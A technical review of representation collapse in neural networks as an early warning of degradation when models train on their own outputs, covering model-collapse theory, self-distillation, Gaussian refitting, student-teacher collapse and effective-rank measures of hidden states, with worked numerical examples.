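# Representation collapse inside neural networks as an early warning of degradation in self-training

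## Self-training loops and the signals inside a model

Representation collapse is a loss of variety in a neural network's representations, the long lists of numbers it computes from each input on the way to an output. In a healthy network, different inputs produce usefully different lists. When the lists become too similar or vary in only a few ways, the network has less information for telling inputs apart. Collapse is a candidate warning sign in self-training, where a model learns from text, labels or targets that it or an earlier version of it produced. Such a model can get worse without a labelled test to reveal the decline, so researchers have looked for signals inside the network that change before the outputs visibly fail.

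### One generation of the loop

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes text by drawing one token after another. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, set out the loop in its plainest form. Take a model that has learned from real text and draw a corpus of new texts from it. Then continue training that model on the corpus, on the usual task of predicting each next token, for a fixed number of tokens. The updated model writes the next corpus. One such round is a generation. If $p_t$ is the model after $t$ generations, $D_t$ the corpus and $A$ the training procedure, then

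$$D_t \sim p_{t-1}, \qquad p_t = A(p_{t-1}; D_t).$$

Gupte and colleagues ran five generations of self-training on two small open models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and compared the results with a control trained equally long on fresh real text. Pythia's perplexity (its prediction error on real text, where lower is better) rose from 23.2 to about 30 even in the control, so comparing generation 5 only with generation 0 would overstate the damage from self-training. At generation 5, perplexity was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. These figures come from a single training run per condition.

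Loops outside the laboratory are rarely this pure. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) represents each round's training set as a mixture of human and synthetic data, with a parameter for the synthetic share. The outcome also depends on whether new data replace the old data or are added to them. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves that simple statistical models collapse unless the amount of data grows fast enough or earlier data are kept.

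Pseudo-labelling runs the loop on labels instead of text. A weakly trained network labels unlabelled images, and ordinary supervised training then treats those labels as true. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) traces the method back to 2013. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) took it to an extreme by training an image classifier over 25 generations, first on 5,000 correctly labelled pictures, then on a half-synthetic mix, and from generation 2 onwards only on its own labels. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version for language models, in which the model answers a maths problem many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and reinforcement learning rewards every attempt that matches it.

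In self-distillation, a student model learns to match the token probabilities of a teacher derived from the same model. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) describes a common variant in which the student writes an answer from the problem alone, and a frozen copy of the original model, given the reference solution as well, scores that answer token by token. This variant therefore uses labels. How far errors compound depends a good deal on whether the teacher is updated during training, and the evidence conflicts on whether updating it helps. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher identical to the current student made training diverge, that a frozen teacher was stable but weaker, and that a slow moving average of the student worked best. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*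 (2026), even a slow moving average harmed a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model more than a frozen teacher did, because a more confident student produced a more confident teacher, which made the student more confident still.

Value learning is the oldest of these loops. In reinforcement learning a value network estimates how much future reward an action will bring. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study the usual way of training one, where the target for each action is

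$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{k-1}(s', a').$$

Here $r$ is the reward just observed, the only term that comes from the environment. The discount factor is $\gamma$, and $Q_{k-1}$ is the previous version of the network, applied to the next state $s'$ and its possible actions $a'$.

Repeated use of an unchanged model does not count as self-training. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a model that repeatedly rewrites its own output without updating its parameters, so there is nothing inside the model for a monitor to track from round to round.

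### Missing labels, and a loss that needs none

He and colleagues give two reasons why correct answers are scarce: paying people to provide them is expensive, and in fields where models approach or pass human experts, reliable answers are hard to get at any price. Measurements from the training loop itself can't replace those answers. Training loss measures agreement with targets that the model produced, so it can stay low while the model and its targets both become less accurate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that when models were rewarded for their own certainty instead of for verified answers, performance collapsed in every setting under prolonged training. Majority voting helped only models already specialised in mathematics.

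Held-out loss is the model's average prediction error on a fixed set of real text that it never trains on, and perplexity is the exponential of that loss. Computing held-out loss needs no labels, because the next word of a real document is already the right answer. He and colleagues describe this as "latent ground truth" in unlabelled text. Anyone who set aside some human writing before the loop began can compute held-out loss at every checkpoint, so it is the obvious alternative to any internal signal.

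It does not cover everything. An image classifier running on unlabelled pictures has no equivalent. Zhang also argues that an average over ordinary text depends mostly on common cases, so a model could lose rare ones for some time before the average moved. Zhang's argument is the main reason to look inside the model, but it is an empirical claim that may or may not hold for a given loop.

### Hidden states as points

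A network computes in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. The vector a layer computes for one token or input is called a hidden state. In the Atari-playing networks of Kumar and colleagues, the layer before the output produces 512 numbers per input, so each input is a point in a 512-dimensional space.

To compare checkpoints on the same inputs, the monitor runs a fixed collection of them, called a probe set, through every checkpoint. Zhang used 2,000 prompts. Without a probe set, the cloud of points could narrow just because the inputs did. Kumar and colleagues drew their inputs from the training data, which also changed in the experiments where the agent kept collecting new experience.

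Two dimensions are enough to show the algebra. Suppose four inputs have the hidden states (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). On paper they form a cloud stretched along the diagonal. The covariance matrix summarises its shape. For $N$ points $z_i$ with mean $\bar z$ it is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)(z_i - \bar z)^T = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 2.5s are the variances of the two coordinates, and the 2 measures how strongly they rise and fall together. The eigenvalues of $C$ are the variances along the cloud's own axes: 4.5 along the diagonal and 0.5 across it. The singular values, computed directly from the table of centred points, are 4.24 and 1.41. Squaring them and dividing by the number of points gives the eigenvalues. The ratio is 9 to 1 for the eigenvalues and 3 to 1 for the singular values, so rank measures based on one will give different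 results from those based on the other.

| The four points | Variance along the diagonal | Variance across it | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2), (−2, −1) | 4.5 | 0.5 | no collapse |
| (1.5, 1.5) twice, (−1.5, −1.5) twice | 4.5 | 0 | dimensional collapse |
| (0, 0) four times | 0 | 0 | complete collapse |

Dimensional collapse occurs when the points occupy far fewer directions than the layer offers, and complete collapse occurs when every input maps to the same point. The middle row also shows why spread and rank are separate measurements. Total variance drops only from 5 to 4.5, but the points now vary along one direction instead of two, so (2, 1) and (1, 2) have become identical.

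Real networks do this. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, trained an image network under an objective that explicitly pushes different images apart, and several of its 128 embedding directions still shrank to practically nothing. (They report singular values of the covariance matrix itself, which equal its eigenvalues, so the term alone does not settle which spectrum a paper means.)

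### Four places to take a reading

Hidden states are the most direct place to look, but the layer matters. Gupte and colleagues fitted a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few learned features, to the original model and tracked how poorly it described later generations. In Gemma, the gap between these generations and the control barely grew at layer 5 but became large at layer 19.

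Weights are the parameters that training adjusts. A monitor can compute the spectrum of a weight matrix, or of the change that training made to it, without running any inputs through the model.

Zhang's main signal is the entropy of the model's predictions on the probe set, which is high when probability spreads over many tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. Computing it requires the predicted probabilities but not access to the layers.

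Generated text is the signal most remote from the model's internals. A separate, frozen encoder network converts each text into a vector, and the usual geometric measures are applied to those vectors. In *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, Patel (2026) had three copies of one 14-billion-parameter model solve 100 school maths problems under different role instructions. The vectors for their answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.888, where 1 means the same direction, and an effective rank (the number of directions in appreciable use) of 2.17 out of 3. A different encoder, on 50 problems, gave 0.908 and 2.09. The same model produced the answers in both cases, so these measurements depend partly on the encoder.

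Strictly, only hidden states and weights are internal, but the field's terms make this easy to miss. Patel's "representational collapse" is a property of texts, in a set-up with no training, and Zhang's "hidden contraction" relies mostly on output probabilities. A result about one kind of signal is weak evidence about another.

### Other things called collapse

In model collapse, a model's output distribution loses rare cases. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a fair die that is rolled ten times and then reweighted to match the results. If no 2 came up, the new die can never roll a 2, and neither can any die made from it. Ten rolls miss at least one face about 73 per cent of the time. According to Ott's summary of earlier experiments, language models lose rare patterns first, while average performance still looks stable, and only later narrow as a whole. *When Sample Selection Bias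 Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) distinguishes two definitions of the term, neither of which refers to hidden states: some authors mean rising prediction error on the original data, and others mean shrinking variance in what the model generates.

A fall in the rank of a network's representations is not in itself a fault. In neural collapse, which occurs in classifiers trained to near-zero error, the last layer's representations converge to one point per class, with the class means evenly spaced. A ten-class network in that state uses at most nine directions once the overall mean is subtracted, however wide the layer. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, found that language models move towards this geometry as they grow, and that the movement is associated with better generalisation.

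The rank of a LoRA adapter is yet another quantity. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices. An engineer picks their shared dimension $r$ in advance, which caps the rank of the correction. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, use "rank collapse" for an abrupt failure as $r$ increases. Accuracy on hard maths problems fell from 73.1 per cent at $r = 64$ to 4.7 per cent at $r = 128$, and the failed corrections concentrated in relatively few directions. Their reward came from verified answers, so the study did not involve self-training, and they measured the spectrum of a weight change.

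### What an early warning has to do

An alarm is a rule applied to a signal, for example "entropy has fallen below half its starting value". Visible failure is degradation in the outputs or held-out loss past a stated threshold. Lead time is the number of steps or generations from the alarm to visible failure, and it is negative when the alarm comes later.

How much warning entropy gives can depend on the threshold for failure. Zhang uses the entropy rule just given and counts failure from the point where perplexity passes five times its lowest value so far and stays above that level. One can apply the same rule to a run Zhang reports of the older model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Entropy started at 3.48 and fell below half of that at generation 4. Perplexity reached its minimum of 23.0 at generation 2 and passed five times that value at generation 7, so the lead time is three generations. If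 failure is instead defined as a doubling of perplexity, the lead time is zero, because perplexity reached 50.1 at generation 4. With a threshold of a 5 per cent rise, the alarm comes one generation after failure.

A useful warning has to fire before the output measurement that takes the least computation, with that measurement set to a reasonable sensitivity. When real text is available, the measurement to compare against is held-out loss. When the model's probabilities are unavailable, the generated text still provides some information. *No Model Required* (2026) uses only that text to estimate its entropy rate, which is roughly how unpredictable each stretch is given what precedes it. Over six generations of fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.454 with a measure based on the model's own probabilities. The agreement is modest, but the estimate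 takes very little computation.

The other requirement is that a detector stay silent on healthy runs, meaning runs known not to have degraded. A rule that fires constantly will precede every failure, but it will also raise false alarms on healthy runs. In *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, Mullett (2026) therefore accepted a detector only if it fired on 3 to 7 per cent of control cases. No detector passed in tests on financial markets and film recommendations; for language-model training, Mullett checked only the direction of change. One standard method fired on 14 of 38 control periods in the markets and on only 4 of the 16 periods with a real event. Mullett's own detector raised no alarm for any of the 4,755 control users or the 35,584 users whose recommendations did collapse.

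## Why training on a model's own outputs can shrink representations

Representation collapse can serve as an early warning only if self-training changes representations in a consistent way. Two models simple enough to solve by hand suggest that it does. In repeated self-distillation, each round of fitting shrinks the weaker components of the targets used in the next round. When a Gaussian is repeatedly refit to its own samples, sampling noise alone narrows it. Neither model has a hidden layer, so a separate argument is needed to show how far each result applies to deep networks.

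### Repeated self-distillation

Ridge regression fits a function to data and charges a penalty for functions that are large or rough, with a constant $c$ setting the size of the penalty. In its kernel form, a similarity score for every pair of training inputs fills a matrix. Each eigenvector of that matrix is a pattern of values across the training set, and a large eigenvalue $\lambda$ marks a pattern that the function can follow at little cost. If the targets contain an amount $y$ of one pattern, the fit contains the amount $f$ that minimises

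$$(f-y)^2+\frac{c}{\lambda}f^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+c}\,y.$$

Self-distillation uses each round's fitted values as the next round's targets. This adds no new information, and every round multiplies each component by its own fixed factor, $\lambda/(\lambda + c)$, where $\lambda$ is the component's eigenvalue. With eigenvalues of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 and $c = 0.1$, the factors are 0.91, 0.83 and 0.50. If all three components start at 1, they shrink to 0.62, 0.40 and 0.03 after five rounds. The effective rank is $\exp(-\sum p_i \ln p_i)$, where $p_i$ is component $i$ divided by the sum of all three. It falls from 3 to about 2.19.

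The original result comes from *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020), where $c$ varies between rounds. The paper fixes the training error allowed in each fit, and $c$ takes whatever value produces that error. As the targets shrink, the same error becomes larger relative to them, so $c$ rises. In the example, a tolerance that gives $c = 0.1$ in the first round gives 0.30 in the second and 1.17 in the third. After that, the targets are smaller than the allowed error, so the zero function meets the requirement and every later fit is zero.

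| Round | Components, $c$ fixed | Effective rank | Components, training error fixed | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.91, 0.83, 0.50 | 2.91 | 0.91, 0.83, 0.50 | 2.91 |
| 2 | 0.83, 0.69, 0.25 | 2.72 | 0.70, 0.52, 0.12 | 2.53 |
| 3 | 0.75, 0.58, 0.13 | 2.51 | 0.32, 0.16, 0.01 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 0.68, 0.48, 0.06 | 2.33 | 0, 0, 0 | undefined |
| 5 | 0.62, 0.40, 0.03 | 2.19 | 0, 0, 0 | undefined |

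The fixed-$c$ version therefore gets the direction right but understates the speed, and its components never quite reach zero. What it gains is a closed formula. Mobahi and colleagues have no closed formula for their recurrence and prove bounds instead: weak components shrink faster than strong ones, and the fit survives at least a certain number of rounds. (The bound on rounds is loose. In the example it guarantees less than one, and the fit lasts three.)

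Repeated fitting can widen the gap between components more than a heavier penalty in a single fit can. However large $c$ becomes, one fit leaves the strongest component at most ten times as large as the weakest, because ten is the ratio of their eigenvalues. Five rounds at $c = 0.1$ leave it twenty times as large.

The theorem connects to deep learning through very wide networks, which behave like kernel regression with a fixed kernel when trained on squared error in small steps. Because the kernel is fixed, the features do not change, but the learned function makes less use of them. Hidden states would lose rank only if the network's features adapted to the impoverished targets. Practical networks do adapt their features, but the theorem does not cover them.

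Mobahi and colleagues also ran more than ten rounds of self-distillation on two standard image networks, ResNet and VGG. Accuracy on the original training labels fell from round to round, while test accuracy first rose and then declined. Increasing regularisation should produce both patterns, but accuracy curves can't show that hidden states lost rank. The early rise in test accuracy means that some contraction is good for the model, so an alarm shouldn't treat all contraction as degradation.

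### Refitting a Gaussian to its own samples

Contraction also happens when nothing penalises complexity. One example is repeatedly fitting a Gaussian to data, drawing a new sample from the fit, and replacing the data with that sample. Let the covariance estimate be unbiased with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, where $\nu$ is one less than the sample size if the mean is estimated from the same sample.

In one dimension, each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor whose average is exactly 1, so the expected variance never changes. The variance in a typical run still shrinks, because a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 0.99 of the original. The expected logarithm of the factor is about $-1/\nu$, and these logarithms add up over the generations. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance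 goes to zero with probability one, on a timescale of roughly $n$ generations when each generation has $n$ samples. The expected variance stays constant because a dwindling number of runs have very large variance.

In $d$ dimensions the total variance is the trace of the covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$ (the sum of its eigenvalues), and the determinant is their product. For one generation,

$$\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{t+1}]=\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t],$$

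$$\mathbb{E}[\ln\det\Sigma_{t+1}]-\mathbb{E}[\ln\det\Sigma_t]=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\psi\!\left(\tfrac{\nu-i+1}{2}\right)+\ln\tfrac{2}{\nu}\right]\approx-\frac{d(d+1)}{2\nu}.$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which gives the expected logarithm of a chi-squared variable. For large $x$, $\psi(x)\approx\ln x-1/(2x)$, so the $i$-th term is about $-i/\nu$, and summing the terms from $i=1$ to $d$ gives the result. With $d = 10$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$, the log-determinant falls by about 0.055 per generation.

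Applying the same formula to the $k$ widest directions instead of all $d$ shows which directions lose variance fastest. In the long run, the logarithm of the largest variance drops by about $1/\nu$ per generation, the second largest by $2/\nu$, and the tenth by $10/\nu$. The narrow directions disappear first, so the effective rank falls.

Spread barely changes at first. In a round ten-dimensional cloud, errors in different directions partly cancel in the total, so the expected logarithm of total variance falls by only 0.0001 a generation. The average log-variance per direction falls by 0.0055, which is 55 times as fast. After 100 generations, the geometric mean of the ten variances has typically dropped by about 42 per cent. Total variance has typically wandered by 15 or 20 per cent in either direction, with a downward drift of 1 or 2 per cent. A plot of rank would therefore show a trend,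 while a plot of spread would look like noise. Which measure falls depends on the cause of the contraction. In the ridge example both do, and the sum of squared components drops from 3 to 0.55.

The centre of the cloud drifts as well. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, proves that drift in the mean and contraction in the variance contribute equally to the total loss of information, so having to estimate the variance as well as the mean doubles the rate of degradation. For example, in a single generation in one dimension, estimating the mean from $n$ samples adds $1/(2n)$ on average to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, and estimating the variance adds about the same amount.

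Contraction adds more error relative to drift when correlations must also be estimated. With a full covariance matrix, drift in the mean adds an error of $d/(2n)$ and contraction of the covariance adds $d(d+1)/(4\nu)$, so in ten dimensions contraction adds about five and a half times as much error as drift. A measure computed on centred points cannot detect the drift, but a comparison with a reference model can.

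This model carries over to deep networks more loosely than ridge regression does. Its Gaussian is a distribution over data, so the result applies to outputs rather than hidden states. Hidden states on a fixed probe set would narrow only if the network stopped computing distinctions that its training text no longer required. That seems plausible, but it is an additional assumption that only experiments on recursively trained language models can test.

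The rate does not transfer either, because nothing in a network with billions of weights corresponds neatly to $d$ or $\nu$. Suresh and colleagues expect forgetting to be slow if large models estimate nearly as well as the theory allows. In their model of a vocabulary, a word that occurs $m$ times in the original corpus has a chance of at least $1-e^{-m/k}$ of still having non-zero probability after $k$ generations. After 100 generations, that chance is at least 63 per cent for a word that occurred 100 times and at least 1 per cent for a word that occurred once.

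Real training is unlikely to be that clean. For a Gaussian refitted without old data, Ott requires the sample size to grow faster than linearly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the successive estimates as a random walk. When a small bias pushes every step the same way, the sample has to grow even faster, by more than the square of the generation number. Sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before it generates, is one such bias. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) report in *Preventing Model Collapse* that earlier theory shows a loop without human data can end near a single outcome or near the uniform distribution, so contraction isn't the only possible result.

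### When the teacher follows the student

Many versions of student-teacher training act directly on hidden states, because their targets are representations. In a common form for images, the student computes a vector from one view of a picture, such as a crop or a partly masked copy. A small extra network, the predictor, uses this vector to guess the one that the teacher computes from another view. The loss is the squared distance between the guess and the teacher's vector. If both networks produce the same vector for every picture, the guess is always right and the loss is zero, its lowest possible value. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, prove this for objectives that draw matching views together without pushing different pictures apart.

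The argument applies only if the target can itself become constant. A frozen teacher still gives different outputs for different inputs, so a constant student would match it badly. Collapse is a risk when the teacher is updated from the student. Using a slowly updated average of the student's weights as the teacher (a "momentum" teacher) can delay collapse, but Giakoumoglou and colleagues show that if the student settles in a collapsed state, the average settles there too. Their proof assumes that the student settles, and it simplifies how the two networks interact.

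Many such systems nevertheless train well. De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, explain this by asking whether training is actually attracted to the collapsed solution. For a linear network close to that solution, they compare two forces along each direction $i$: a drive $\gamma_i$, which comes from the overlap between the two views and the predictor's alignment with the target, and a decay $\sigma_i$. The direction grows if

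$$\mu_i=\frac{\gamma_i}{\sigma_i}>1$$

and dies out if the ratio is below 1. The directions above 1 also set a ceiling on the rank that can emerge. Multiplying the predictor's weights by $a$ multiplies the drive by $a$ and the decay by $a^2$, so a predictor that starts with smaller weights makes escape easier. The speed of the teacher's moving average changes how fast a direction grows or decays without changing which directions grow. More than 800 configurations of a small model for tabular data showed the predicted boundary. The theory describes the start of training, however, and a trained model that begins to lose directions in a later self-training loop is in a different situation.

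Changing the objective gives a firmer guarantee. A penalty on low variance is positive when all outputs are identical, so the constant solution no longer has the lowest loss. Some methods also penalise correlation between coordinates, which discourages dimensional collapse but can't prevent complete collapse alone, because the penalty is zero for a constant output. Pushing the representations of different pictures apart also rules out a constant output, but Giakoumoglou and colleagues show that this push stops strengthening as the representations become alike. In their small image model, adding an explicit penalty to this push raised accuracy from 51.6 to 55.0 per cent.

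Jing and colleagues give two reasons why such training still loses some directions. First, if the artificial distortions of a picture vary more along a direction than the pictures themselves do, the weights along it shrink. Second, in a network with more than one layer, a direction grows faster the stronger it already is, so weak directions fall behind. Strong components also pull away from weak ones in the ridge model, but here this results from the network's layered structure, without an added penalty.

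### What stops the contraction

Borkar (2025), in *A Theoretical Basis for Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, finds that a recursively trained distribution approaches a different limit when an external source contributes samples, even if its contribution is small. In the Gaussian model, real samples keep pulling the estimate back towards the same place. Without them, every sample comes from the previous fit and nothing corrects the sampling errors.

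Keeping old data prevents the contraction from continuing indefinitely, though some error remains. If each generation adds an equal batch to a growing pool, the hundredth batch is about 1% of the pool, so its errors move the fit only slightly. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) gives exact limits for the case where every batch after the first is synthetic. The expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice its value after the first batch. The expected covariance loses at most $2/n_r$ of its true size, where $n_r$ is the number of original samples. With 20 original samples, the loss is at most a tenth, however many generations follow.

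External verification adds information by having a unit test, a proof checker or a person reject bad outputs before the model trains on the rest. Marchi and colleagues note that verification adds a good deal of computation and depends heavily on the verifier's quality. No verifier can bring back a rare kind of answer that the model has stopped producing.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, propose filtering synthetic data by the model's own confidence, without an outside check. In their theory, errors grow exponentially when real data are insufficient, and they offer the filter as a remedy for that shortage. The filter should be treated with some caution, because performance collapsed in the reinforcement-learning experiments that rewarded a model for its own certainty. Filtering is a milder use of confidence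 than rewarding it, but both rely on confidence continuing to track accuracy.

### Whether a fixed share of real data is enough

Turgeman and Tirer answer yes, for a Gaussian with accumulated data. They mix fresh real samples into each batch without marking which are real. If $\alpha_t$ is the synthetic share of batch $t$, $n_b(t)$ its size and $N_{t+1}$ the size of the pool once it has been added, the fit converges to the truth exactly when

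$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_b(t)}{N_{t+1}}=\infty.$$

Each term is the fraction of the pool made up of newly added real data. The sum is infinite for any fixed share of real data, even 1 per cent. With equal batches, it is also infinite if the share shrinks like $1/\ln t$, but finite if the share shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$.

Even when the error shrinks to zero in the limit, convergence can be too slow to be useful. The mean converges at the same rate as with purely real data while under half of each batch is synthetic, but much more slowly beyond that. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data at 90 per cent synthetic and about $10^{15}$ times as much at 99 per cent. In simulations that began with 20 real samples and added 10 a round, the error first rose by 25 per cent at the 90 per cent share and by 62 per cent at the 99 per cent share, then began to fall. An image-generating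 diffusion model partly followed the same pattern. Its image quality improved on its starting level at every synthetic share below 100 per cent, but at high shares it stopped improving, which the theory does not predict.

Telling real from synthetic data helps most in this regime. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) shows that weighting the two separately does substantially better than pooling them. This requires knowing which is which, and text collected from the web is seldom labeled as real or synthetic.

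*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that gradually reducing the fraction of real data must fail in the long run, and that a constant fraction does better for the same total of real data. Turgeman and Tirer, however, allow the fraction to shrink if it does so slowly enough. This apparent conflict may arise because their training loop keeps all earlier data, so each new synthetic batch counts for less.

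Researchers also haven't settled how large the share of human data must be in high-dimensional problems. Marchi and colleagues argue that earlier bounds were too lenient because they used Euclidean distance. That distance tends to zero even between two distributions with no outcomes in common, if each spreads its probability over enough outcomes. With a distance that avoids this problem, their guarantee suggests a ratio of human to synthetic data that grows faster than $n^{5/2}$ for $n$ possible outcomes. Taken literally, 100 outcomes would require over 100,000 human samples per synthetic one. This figure is not a practical guide, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a loop with less human data may still avoid collapse.

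The strongest negative answer is Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, who study linear regression on a mixture of real and synthetic data. As the total amount of data grows, an extra error remains, approximately

$$\zeta\approx p_2^2\operatorname{tr}\Delta,$$

where $p_2$ is the synthetic share and $\Delta$ measures how far the rule behind the synthetic labels departs from the true one. Even 1 per cent of synthetic data therefore puts a floor under the error, and larger training sets cannot lower it. The word "collapse" suggests more than this result delivers. By the same formula, the floor at 1 per cent is a ten-thousandth of the one for purely synthetic data.

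Both results can be true because they assume different sources of synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the flawed source fixed, so its errors never shrink. In the Gaussian loop, the model that generates the data is refitted to real samples, so its errors shrink. On this reading, a fixed share of real data is enough if it also corrects the generator.

Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, reach a compatible conclusion for groups of models that train on one another's outputs. They count a model as collapsed when its error is far higher than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. A model can avoid collapse without seeing any natural data, as long as everything it learns from traces back to a stable source. In one of their examples, a model learns from both a stable source and a second model that trains only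 on its own outputs. The stable source does not prevent the first model from collapsing along with the second.

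## Measuring the effective rank of hidden states

Effective rank is the number of directions that hidden states use appreciably. To measure it, a monitor runs the probe set through a checkpoint, collects the hidden states of one layer, computes their spectrum and reduces it to a single number. Every step involves a choice, and some choices change the number more than real damage to the model would. For example, two common definitions of effective rank give 1.06 and 120 on the same hidden states from one undamaged language model.

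### From probe set to spectrum

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) describes the procedure in enough detail to reproduce it. Wang used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model with 28 layers and 1,024 numbers in each hidden state. The probe set is 256 passages from a public collection of instructions and answers, each cut off at 256 tokens and kept out of all training data. Wang tokenized the passages once and reused the same tokens at every checkpoint.

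The hidden states form a table $Z$ with $N$ rows and $d$ columns. Wang gives each token its own row and leaves out padding (filler that brings short passages up to full length), which produces about 31,000 rows. Averaging each passage into one "pooled" vector is also common, but here it would produce only 256 rows, which can vary in at most 255 directions however healthy the model is. The ranks from the two methods aren't comparable, because token vectors reflect variety among words in context, while pooled vectors reflect variety among whole passages.

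The next choice is which layer to measure. Wang mainly uses the last layer, with layer 14 as a comparison. Qwen3 rescales its hidden states just before predicting the next token, and the software library Wang used returns the last layer's states after this rescaling but the middle layers' states without it. A plot of rank against depth can therefore show a jump at the last layer that comes only from the rescaling.

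A monitor can itself rescale every token vector to the same length so that longer vectors don't dominate. Wang sets each vector's squared length to $d$. Setting it to 1 gives the same effective rank, which depends only on the proportions of the spectrum. Wang does not also give every dimension the same variance, because unequal variance across dimensions is part of what the monitor should detect.

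Then there is centring, which means subtracting the average vector $\bar z$ from every row. Without it, the spectrum mixes the shape of the cloud with its distance from the origin:

$$\frac{1}{N}Z^TZ = C + \bar z\bar z^T,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix. Adding 10 to every coordinate of the earlier four points, (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1), leaves the differences between them unchanged. The larger singular value nevertheless rises from 4.24 to 28.6 while the smaller stays at 1.41, and RankMe falls from 1.75 to 1.21. Hidden states in language models have large averages, so this matters in practice. RankMe in its original form does not centre, whereas the covariance effective rank always does. Wang found that centring can even decide whether RankMe rises or falls as a model degrades.

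The decomposition itself takes little computation. Because the hidden-state matrix has far more rows than columns, one can sum a $d \times d$ matrix as the tokens pass through and then find its eigenvalues. Wang computes the sum in 64-bit arithmetic, although the model runs in 16-bit. One measurement took about seven seconds on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

### Seven ways to summarise a spectrum

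Suppose a centred matrix has singular values $\sigma_k$ of 10, 5, 1 and 1. The covariance eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of these values, so we can take $\lambda_k = \sigma_k^2$, which gives 100, 25, 1 and 1. Let $p_k$ be each singular value's share of their sum, and $q_k$ each eigenvalue's share of the total variance. The table gives seven summaries of this spectrum and shows how each changes if one weak direction disappears or the strongest one doubles.

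| Measure | Definition | 10, 5, 1, 1 | 10, 5, 1, 0 | 20, 5, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | $\exp(-\sum p_k \ln p_k)$ | 2.73 | 2.29 | 2.18 |
| Covariance effective rank | $\exp(-\sum q_k \ln q_k)$ | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.29 |
| Participation ratio | $(\sum\lambda_k)^2/\sum\lambda_k^2$ | 1.52 | 1.49 | 1.14 |
| Stable rank | $\sum\lambda_k/\lambda_1$ | 1.27 | 1.26 | 1.07 |
| Directions holding 95% of variance | smallest $k$ with $q_1+\dots+q_k \ge 0.95$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
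| Decay exponent (αReQ) | slope $\alpha$ in $\lambda_k \propto k^{-\alpha}$ | 3.68 | undefined | 4.69 |
| Log-determinant | $\sum \ln\lambda_k$ | 7.82 | $-\infty$ | 9.21 |

The first four measures all count directions. If a cloud's variance were spread equally over exactly $D$ directions, each measure would equal $D$. They differ in how much weight they give to the strongest direction, which accounts for 59 per cent of the sum of the singular values but 79 per cent of the sum of the eigenvalues. Their order in the table holds for any centred data: RankMe is at least the covariance effective rank, which is at least the participation ratio, which is at least the stable rank.

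That order also determines how strongly each measure responds to the loss of a weak direction. RankMe falls by 16 per cent, the covariance effective rank by 4 per cent and the stable rank by less than 1 per cent, while the 95 per cent count does not change. If self-training removes narrow directions first, as happens with the repeatedly refitted Gaussian, RankMe should respond sooner than the measures below it in that order. For the same reason, it is also more sensitive to noise in directions that hardly matter.

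When the strongest direction doubles, the four counting measures fall and the log-determinant rises, because it depends on the overall size of the cloud as well as its shape. Wang removes the effect of size by comparing it with the log-determinant of a perfectly round cloud that has the same total variance $T$:

$$\Delta H = \frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{T}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\ln\det C.$$

This "anisotropy deficit" is zero when the variances are equal and grows as they become more unequal. In the example, it rises from 3.00 to 4.74 when the strongest direction doubles.

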